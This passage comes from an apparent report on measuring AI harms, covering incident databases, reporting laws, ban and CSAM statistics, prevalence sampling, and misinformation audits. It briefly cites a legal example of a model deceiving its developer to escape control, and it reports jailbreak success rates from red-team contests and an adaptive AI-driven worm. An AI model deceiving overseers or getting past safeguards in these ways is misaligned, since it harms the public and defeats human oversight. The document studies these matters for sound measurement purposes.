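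The researchers did better when they read the reports instead of counting them. They used the database to work out when Waymo's cars first appeared in California, when Cruise expanded there and when it withdrew. Their existing knowledge of the industry's history must have helped. Still, the exercise suggests that incident records are better evidence of what kinds of incidents happen than of how often they happen. Where data from mandatory reporting exist, an index should use them to count incidents and use news reports to help explain them.

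### What the press pays attention to

Some kinds of harm are more likely than others to become news, and those likelihoods change over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It then tracked each theme's share of the coverage and found that some shares increased, some fluctuated and some declined.

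A category's share of incidents can fall even when the harm hasn't, because the shares always add up to 100%. If the press reports 50 privacy incidents every month while the monthly total grows from 500 to 1,000, privacy's share falls from 10% to 5%. A share can also rise without any increase in harm, such as when a single lawsuit draws reporters to a harm that has existed for years.

The study therefore tracks public attention well but harm poorly. Using its shares of coverage as weights in an index would be a mistake, since a harm would then count for less whenever journalists lost interest in it. The shares are better used as a warning. If a sub-index rises in the same months as its theme's share of coverage, the compilers should look for a source outside the news before announcing that harm has increased.

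### Estimating the incidents that both databases miss

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much is missing from both. Ecologists use the idea to estimate animal populations: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what fraction of a second catch carries a mark. Suppose one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 120 are in both. The first database then contains 120 of the second's 300, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. In general:

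```
estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number in both
                = (400 × 300) / 120 = 1,000
```

Together the two databases hold 580 different incidents, so about 420 are missing. This estimate is valid only if being in one database does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. Databases that both rely on the news do not meet this condition.

First, a harm that no journalist reports cannot appear in either list, so at best the calculation above estimates the number of incidents in the news. If there were 2,000 incidents and only half reached the press, it would still give 1,000.

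Second, famous incidents are likely to be in both lists. Suppose that of the 1,000 incidents in the news, 200 are famous and each database has a 90% chance of including each one. Of the 800 obscure incidents, the first database includes 27.5% and the second 15%. The lists still have about 400 and 300 entries, but now 195 are in both, and the estimate falls to 615.

Poor matching, by contrast, inflates the estimate. If the compilers fail to recognise half of the 120 shared incidents, perhaps because the databases describe them in different languages, the estimate doubles to 2,000. So a compiler should check the matches by hand before publishing the result as a probable minimum. The estimate is far more informative if one list comes from a source other than the news, such as police complaints, hospital records or compulsory reports. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions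 to its monitor. Researchers who merge databases should also record how many duplicates they remove, because the estimate is calculated from that number.

### What the law makes companies report

Compulsory reports would not depend on press coverage, but the laws that apply to AI developers cover few companies and mostly extreme events. In the EU's terms, a provider develops an AI system or model, and a deployer uses one in its own work. Frontier developers train the most capable models.

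| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | Fixed periods that start once the provider knows of the incident and the link |
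| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's definition is the broadest. The list of serious incidents on Agent Liability EU, a website for companies that use AI, is close to the OECD's list of harms, except that damage to health, infrastructure, property or the environment must be serious. An index could use much of this. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the reporting deadlines in Article 73 begin only once the provider has established a causal link or finds one reasonably likely, so the rule does little for harms lost at the attribution step. Article 73 may also produce little data for some time, because the EU has moved the compliance deadline for most listed high-risk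 systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

The American laws are aimed at catastrophes, and none of them would count a wrongful arrest, a refused welfare payment or an ordinary voice-clone fraud. KPMG's summary of the state laws lists, as examples of a critical safety incident, stolen model weights that lead to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's shorter deadline applies on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York will also let members of the public file reports, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

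The Hugging Face breach showed how much incident counts depend on the wording of reporting rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while Californian officials said the breach did not meet their state's threshold. An index that added up mandatory reports would have recorded one incident in the EU and none in California, even though California's law had been in force for months. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warn that similar events may not be reportable in the EU either.

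Little of this information becomes public. The laws in California, New York and the EU do not require anyone to publish the reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of 20 other jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Every duty that did exist covered only what the reporting organisation controlled, and no law gave any body the job of combining information across organisations. If ten companies' chatbots each gave the same dangerous advice to a few people, each company might record only its own cases and nobody would see the pattern.

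### The case for reporting beyond frontier models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, published in October, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticized New York's law for identifying frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training them. They argued that risk depends more on how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where it is deployed. They cited University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens on such machines, so a reporting duty on developers alone would miss the incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole deployment supply chain.

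GovAI's brief instead recommends deeper reporting by frontier developers, including near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, followed by independent investigations of the most serious cases. That makes sense for preventing a rare disaster, where investigators can learn more from one near miss studied well than from a thousand minor complaints. But it would do little for a harm index, because a handful of companies reporting a few events a year would produce too few data points to show a trend, and many of the events would be near misses that belong outside the headline figure. Matias and Zhang's proposal is more useful for measuring harm to society.

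It is also harder to carry out. A clinic or small lender that uses AI may not recognise an incident, and may fear a lawsuit if it reports one. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards exist for AI incidents and that transparency will be unreliable until they do. They also expect some organisations to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, which would at least give analysts lists from different sources to compare.

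California's rule for autonomous vehicles may be a more manageable starting point. It covers one industry, applies the same criteria to every company, gives companies ten days to report an incident, and requires them to report the miles they drive. A regulator could adopt a similar rule for AI used in benefit decisions or medical transcription, where the deployers are easy to identify. It could then publish monthly totals for each kind of harm without naming the companies. The totals would provide the count for an index, and anonymity would give companies less reason to hide incidents.

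## Measuring misuse

Incident databases seldom record what people ask AI systems to do, because most requests leave no public trace. The companies that host the systems see far more, because their software scans the conversations. Several publish totals from these scans, and police forces and child protection charities also publish totals. An index needs the misuse rate, the share of an AI system's uses or users with a harmful purpose, which is hard to get from any of these totals.

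### Banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The figure for the second half of 2025 was 1.45 million. The latest edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. If bans measured misuse, these figures would mean that misuse fell by 37% and then rose more than sixteenfold within a year.

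The number of bans depends on how much abuse there is and on how much of it the company catches:

```
bans = abusive accounts × detection rate + accounts banned by mistake
```

Suppose 10,000 accounts are abusive and the company detects 20% of them, which leads to 2,000 bans. The next year abuse falls to 8,000 accounts, but better software detects 50%, so there are 4,000 bans. An outsider who sees only the number of bans cannot tell this fall in abuse from a doubling. For the same reason, a company that detects less abuse, whether by accident or on purpose, appears to have less of it.

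The grounds for a ban can change too. In 2025 Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it also included violations of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use its products. A ban for writing ordinary emails from an unsupported country may now add as much to the total as a ban for writing malware.

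Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 banned users appealed and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those bans, or 10.6%, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year. Reversals were only 0.4% of all bans, but 96.5% of banned users never appealed. The true share of mistaken bans is probably between 0.4% and 10.6%, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Any index that uses ban counts, like the one Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) plot in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has the same problems.

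### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of reports linked to generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Few of the 2025 reports concerned a person who had made or kept an AI-generated image.

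| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports (at least) |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information that police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to know what it was | 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| Material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
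| Users who generated or possessed AI-made material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how Amazon's reports, which came from a scan of its model training data, misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in its reports for the first half of 2025. *The New York Times* described a flood of AI-made images, and the press release for a Senate bill cited its article. About six months later, Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made images. Amazon had looked for matches with known abuse images, and had set the matching threshold so loosely that many of the hits were false. Reports from its AI division rose from about 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day, entirely because Amazon was searching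 more intensively.

The checkbox also misses real cases. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked just over 11,000. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a better starting point for an indicator, the 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made material. Even that number would change with reporting laws. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, largely because a new statute had required companies to report it.

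Individual developers' figures need the same care. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, a rise of 69%. OpenAI reports uploads and requests as well as generated images, and may report the same user or file more than once. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026, 84% came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. These reports mostly show people uploading known material, which is a serious crime, but they are weak evidence of what the model produced. For the previous half-year, Anthropic published the number of pieces of content (5,005) instead of the number of reports, so nobody can calculate a trend.

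### Notices, threat reports and crime statistics

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on their content moderation at least once a year. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). They count users' notices, which are complaints about particular content, and the actions that companies take on their own initiative. The counting rules inflate the totals. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, removing a piece of content and also closing the account counts as two actions, and a warning to a user counts as a suspension. Notices appear under the category that the complainant chose, even if reviewers found no violation.

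Limited scope lowers the counts in transparency reports. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, and only from May to December 2025. These reports do separate actions by detection method, which could help an analyst recognise a surge caused by new detection software.

Threat reports describe selected abusers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in areas including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so the number of cases doesn't measure how common misuse is. The cases also differ greatly in size. In one, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to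 about 200 of its customers. Threat reports are more useful for deciding what to look for elsewhere. In another case, for example, an intruder ran further attacks for about three weeks on a stolen API key, the credential that lets software use a model. That misuse presumably appeared under the key owner's name, so a count of malicious accounts would miss it.

Crime statistics rely on reports from victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marks 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3%). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that this was the first year with such a figure and that the FBI thinks it may be too low. Someone fooled by a cloned voice may still believe it was real. Other victims may blame AI on a hunch,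 which raises the count. As people learn to suspect AI, AI-related complaints will probably rise even if the fraud does not.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. The mix of crimes could explain the whole difference, so these averages don't show that AI makes fraud twice as costly. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the average investment scam costs its victim about $118,500 whether or not AI is involved.

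The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts assessed as realistic abuse in 2025, still a small proportion of all the reports it handles. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives later figures for images alone, with 6,310 in the first half of 2026 against 4,512 in all of 2025. The headline's 40% compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high. The count rises when analysts search for longer or find a large collection, and falls when they mistake realistic AI images for photographs.

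British children can also report images of themselves through the Report Remove service. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing, and children can't report images they don't know exist. But these reports come from victims and don't depend on any AI company's scanning, so they are a useful check on the other series.

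### Prevalence from a random sample

A company can measure misuse without knowing its detection rate by estimating prevalence, the share of conversations that contain the harm. It draws a random sample of conversations, whether or not its software flagged them, and trained readers judge each one against a published standard. Better detection software does not change the result, because every conversation has the same chance of selection.

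If reviewers find 12 cases of misuse in a sample of 10,000 conversations, the estimated prevalence is 0.12%. Another sample would probably contain a slightly different number, so the company should also publish a 95% interval, which here is about 0.06% to 0.21%. If the true prevalence were 0.06%, a sample of this size would contain 12 or more cases only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.21%, the sample would contain 12 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the estimate would be 120,000 cases of misuse a day, with an interval of about 62,000 to 210,000.

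An estimate based on 12 cases of misuse in a sample of 10,000 conversations is too imprecise for a quarterly index. If the next sample contained 18 cases, a rise of 50%, chance alone could easily explain the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 0.12% to 0.18%, an AI company would have to read about 65,000 conversations each quarter.

It can save work by reading more of the conversations that its software flags, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the software flags 1% of conversations, and readers find misuse in 10% of the flagged ones and 0.02% of the rest:

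```
prevalence = 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.02% = 0.12%
```

With 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged conversations, the margin of error would be about half as wide as with 10,000 chosen at random. The company would also learn that its software catches roughly 83% of misuse (0.10 of the 0.12 percentage points). If it published that detection rate along with its bans, outsiders could interpret the number of bans.

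Readers' mistakes matter a great deal when the harm is rare. If they wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as misuse, a sample of 10,000 with 12 real cases will appear to have about 22. A second reader should therefore check every conversation labeled as misuse, and the company should publish how often the two readers disagree. It also has to say whether it is counting conversations or users, since a few people may be responsible for most of the abuse.

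The headline figures on Anthropic's and OpenAI's transparency pages are counts. The best-known prevalence figures from a developer concern users in distress rather than misuse. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that because such events are so rare, small differences in method could change the numbers significantly.

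Social media companies have measured misuse for longer than AI developers have. Since 2018 Facebook has estimated how often its users see content that breaks its rules by having reviewers label a sample of views. In the third quarter of 2020 it removed 22.1 million pieces of hate speech, and hate speech made up about 0.10% to 0.11% of views. By the second quarter of 2021 quarterly removals had risen to 31.5 million, but its share of views had halved to 0.05%. Readers who saw only the removals would have thought the problem was getting worse. Facebook's figures still depend on its own definition of hate speech, which its parent company, Meta, narrowed in January 2025. A developer that changes its standard should label an overlapping sample under both versions, so that readers can see how much of any change comes from the definition.

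### Tests of safeguards as an early warning

Prevalence can only be measured after people have begun to misuse a model, while testers can attack its safeguards as soon as they have access. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of such tests for 78 models. On its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a single jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the safeguards) succeeds. In November 2026, the chance on the chemical weapons benchmark was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

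Attackers can try again, so small differences in how often safeguards fail matter. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure and some requests are harder than others, but a safeguard that fails four times as often is still cause for concern.

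A break rate doesn't measure harm, because it leaves out how often people try. If a company halves its break rate from 4% to 2% while abusers' attempts triple from 100,000 to 300,000, successful breaks rise from 4,000 to 6,000. The testers are also unlike ordinary users. In one of Gray Swan's public prize contests, held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each. They achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts, but only 1,179 contestants succeeded even once. A company's monitoring might have stopped many of the contestants long before they sent that many messages. And when a model does break, its answer may be wrong or freely available elsewhere.

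Index designers cannot wait to count cases involving weapons capable of mass killing, so break rates for models' safeguards may be the only regular data they can get. These rates belong beside the headline harm figure, with the near misses. Their most practical use is helping a company decide what to monitor. If a new model's safeguards against fraud prove weak, the company can sample more conversations about money in the model's first weeks.

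### Misuse that no provider can see

None of the developers' figures covers open-weight models that people run on their own computers, where there are no accounts to ban or conversations to sample. Tests of these models' safeguards apply only to the released version, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. Tools for automated attacks are just as easy to obtain. Anthropic observes that anyone can download frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the machinery that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025.

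Misuse can appear to fall when abusers move from hosted systems to downloaded models. For example, a crackdown might cut the number of people misusing hosted systems from 8,000 to 4,000, while the number misusing downloaded models rises from 2,000 to 7,000. Hosting companies could truthfully report that misuse of their systems had halved, although the total had grown from 10,000 to 11,000.

Matias and Zhang propose reporting duties along the supply chain, which would cover businesses that deploy such models. Criminals won't file reports, so compilers have to measure their misuse from the harm to victims. The IWF counts a fake image, and the FBI a fraud, whichever model was used. Compilers should publish these series next to the providers' prevalence figures. If prevalence falls at every large provider while victims' reports keep rising, abusers may have moved to models that nobody monitors,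 and compilers should check for that before they announce an improvement.

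## Measuring the health of the information ecosystem

Victims of fraud and sexual deepfakes can go to the police or a charity, but a false health video that a million people watch may not produce a single complaint. Most viewers lose little, many never learn that the video was wrong, and the damage is in what a population comes to believe or stops believing. Incident databases measure this kind of harm poorly. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) is a single entry in the organisation's monitor, although it covers a year's change in how leading chatbots answered questions about the news. A count of entries gives it the same weight as one chatbot's bad advice to one person.

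Health officials cannot count the salty meals that caused harm, so they track average blood pressure in a sample of the population. Researchers face the same problem with the information ecosystem and have tried several equivalent measures. Before compilers use one in an AI harm index, they need to know whether a rise would mean more harm, what else could cause the rise, and how much of it is due to AI.

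### False posts on large platforms

The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation is a voluntary set of commitments for platforms, but since July 2025 regulators have used it as a benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act. To accompany the code, the European Digital Media Observatory proposed "structural indicators" that track the state of disinformation on a platform. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025.

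The researchers searched for about 100 keywords per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. This gave them 3.3 million posts. A language model removed irrelevant ones, and the researchers then drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers labelled them, and prevalence followed from three of the labels:

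```
prevalence = false or misleading / (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable)
```

Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first round, from spring 2025, in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*. They drew new keyword lists at random from the original one and recalculated prevalence each time. On TikTok, this widened the 95% interval from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. The table's spring intervals include this uncertainty for TikTok, YouTube and X, but its October intervals do not. The last column is the product of the two before it.

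| Platform | False posts, spring 2025 | False posts, October 2025 | AI-made share of false posts | AI-made false posts as a share of all on-topic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.7% (14.8–26.9) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.0% (12.0–16.0) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 8.2% (5.7–11.0) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 9.3% (6.6–13.6) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
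| Instagram | 7.6% (6.2–9.0) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.7% (0.9–2.6) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 0% | 0% |

Only YouTube's October figure is above its interval for the spring. YouTube gave the researchers access to its API between the two rounds, so part of the rise may come from a change in how they collected videos. Comparisons between platforms also need care, because LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its posts, whereas the researchers had to search the other platforms with a list in which half the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. Each country also had its own fact-checkers, which may explain some of the gap between the prevalence of misinformation on TikTok in France (about 39%) and in Spain (about 17%).

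A real rise in prevalence would mean that false posts made up more of what people saw on these topics. An election, a health scare or a platform's decision to dismiss its fact-checkers could cause that without AI. The share of false posts made with AI helps show whether AI caused the rise, but doesn't settle it. If a propagandist who used to re-caption old war footage now generates new footage, that share rises even though viewers see as many false videos as before.

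The fact-checkers identified AI images and video by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text. As generators improve, reviewers will miss more, and the measured share could fall while the true share grows. Science Feedback also found that only 16.5% of AI-made false posts carried a visible label. Its breakdown gives 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and nothing elsewhere. These are probably percentages of all AI-made false posts rather than rates for each platform, because they add up to about 16.5% and an overall rate cannot be higher than every platform's rate.

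### How much exposure matters

Some researchers think worry about false content is out of proportion to its audience. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 1% of the voters studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

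These results are compatible with a prevalence of 25% on TikTok, because that figure covers only videos about the five topics. If someone watches 200 videos in a day and ten are about those topics, two or three of the ten would be false at TikTok's rate, which is little more than 1% of the day's viewing. The older studies also counted visits or links to known fake news sites, so they would have missed a video like the one Science Feedback describes, in which an AI-generated "doctor" recommends honey to raise testosterone.

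Concentrated exposure is harder for an index to measure. If 1% of users see 80% of the false posts and a platform halves what those users see, average exposure falls by 40% while the other 99% of users see no change. A view-weighted sample cannot distinguish this from a general improvement, since a thousand views may come from a thousand people or from ten. Platforms could show the difference by publishing the share of users who see more than, say, ten false posts a week. Even when average exposure is low, false posts can do serious harm if they lead a small audience to refuse cancer treatment.

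One argument is that people who never see a fake may still start to doubt genuine material, and that this doubt is itself a harm. A politician caught on tape can claim that the recording is AI-generated, and people can dismiss a real photograph of a massacre in the same way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a literary case. In October 2026, days after the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI. If the denial is true, the writer's reputation has suffered even though the story was not AI-generated.

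One argument is that AI fakes can do harm even when few people see them, by increasing doubt. This is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the harm difficult to disprove, because fakes can be blamed for deception if many people see them and for doubt if few do. Anyone who relies on this argument should therefore measure doubt directly. Warnings about AI fakes, including an alarming headline from a harm index, might also increase doubt.

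### Chatbots that repeat false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods. Testers put each of ten false claims to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious prompt designed to get around safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Testing ten chatbots produces 300 answers.

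NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Refusals fell from 31% to 0% as chatbots gained the ability to search the web, so the share of responses that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, an increase of about a third. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts both refusals and false answers, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether chatbots got worse therefore depends on whether refusals count as failures. A harm index should not count them, because a user who gets no answer has not been misled.

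The monthly figures also vary widely. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a fail rate of 40% for June 2025 and 25% for July. The share of answers that repeated a false claim was 20% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives "more than 28%" for January 2026. The hundreds of answers concern only ten claims, and the claims change. If the failure rate varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over ten claims has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the choice of claims alone could produce a swing like the one between July and August. With 100 claims, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

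Rankings of individual chatbots are even less reliable. According to The Decoder, the rates of false answers in August 2025 ranged from 10% for Claude to almost 57%, with Gemini at 16.67%. With 30 answers each, Claude gave three false ones and Gemini five, a difference of two answers.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) has a better design for an index. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions, based on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, to six chatbots and four search engines. Some questions were neutral and others leading, but none were malicious. Chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search, NPR counted only complete failures, meaning answers that never challenged the falsehood and first pages of results on which every relevant link repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search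 engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The comparison partly isolates AI's contribution, because most people who ask a chatbot about the news could have used a search engine instead.

Even a good audit measures how chatbots respond to falsehoods, not how many people encounter them. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use, which is a fair point about exposure. An audit in English may also be a poor guide to what a Russian speaker reads, since *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

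### The AI-written share of the web

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written range from a tenth to three-quarters. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, published *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025). According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite sampled 55,400 pages to estimate the share of new articles that are mainly AI-generated. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples of English pages taken for the Pew Research Center. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages.

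| Estimate | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI-generated content | 74% |
| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | Mainly AI-generated | About 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in an August 2026 web archive | AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a July 2026 web archive | Significant signs of AI authorship | 10% |

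Some of these differences are easy to explain. New pages contain more AI text than old ones, and Bestvater and colleagues found it in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages in their samples had a date, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while the share in the whole archive has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. These trends are consistent, because if half of all new pages are AI-written, the archive's share will keep rising until it is also about half.

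Visokay and colleagues estimate the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8%, more than three times the Pew figure for almost the same month. Both teams used the Common Crawl archive and the same detector, Open Pangram, but they prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for the detector's errors. If such choices can triple the estimate, an index cannot use the estimated share itself.

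Detector errors come in two kinds, and the correction for them is simple if the error rates are known:

```
true share = (flagged share − false positive rate)
             / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)
```

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Surfer, the detector in Graphite's first study, wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. If Surfer flagged 10% of a set of pages, the true share would be (10 − 4.2) / (100 − 4.2 − 0.6), or about 6%. If it flagged 4.2%, there might be no AI text. Missed AI text can matter even more. Visokay and colleagues found that another detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. At that rate, a true share of 20% would look like 3%.

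Error rates also change with the kind of page and as language models improve. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated false positives from pages archived before 2022, when nearly every page flagged as AI-written had to be a mistake, and let the rates differ by language, length and type of site. Pew checked Open Pangram against a commercial detector from the same company. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.61, because both detectors label most pages human and would often agree by chance.

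Even if detectors become very accurate, a rise in AI text need not mean a rise in harm. The least connected sites, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant, account for about four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured. A restaurant owner who uses a chatbot to edit a menu page misleads nobody. Graphite also found that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google. Obscure pages can still do harm if chatbots treat them as evidence, and NewsGuard says propagandists now exploit this. However, auditing chatbots' answers would detect that harm more directly than measuring the amount of AI text.

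### Trust, doubt and press freedom

The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news audiences in 48 markets every year. *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026), the institute's podcast about the latest results, reports that 37% of people trust most news most of the time, down from 40% in each of the two previous years and the lowest figure since tracking began. Trust fell significantly in 29 markets and rose in one. The share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news is 42%, unchanged from the previous year but up from 29% in 2017.

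AI is one of many possible causes. Trust was already falling steeply in many countries before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT. Richard Fletcher, a co-author of the report, says it is very hard to separate causes that operate at the same time, and points to the strong link between trust in news and trust in politics. Only 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7%, and few rely on chatbots alone. According to Press Gazette, about a fifth of people trust chatbots' answers, so people may distrust chatbots too, without chatbots being the reason they distrust newspapers. Lower trust is also not always harmful, since it may be good judgement where the government controls the press.

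A test of whether people can tell real from fake would come closer to measuring the harm of doubt, provided that it scores genuine and fake items separately. Suppose researchers show people 100 genuine pictures and 100 fakes. Last year people believed 80 of the genuine ones and 40 of the fakes. This year they believe 60 and 20. They gave 140 correct answers out of 200 both times, so an overall score would show no change, even though people now reject twice as many genuine pictures. The index should therefore track the share of genuine items that people reject.

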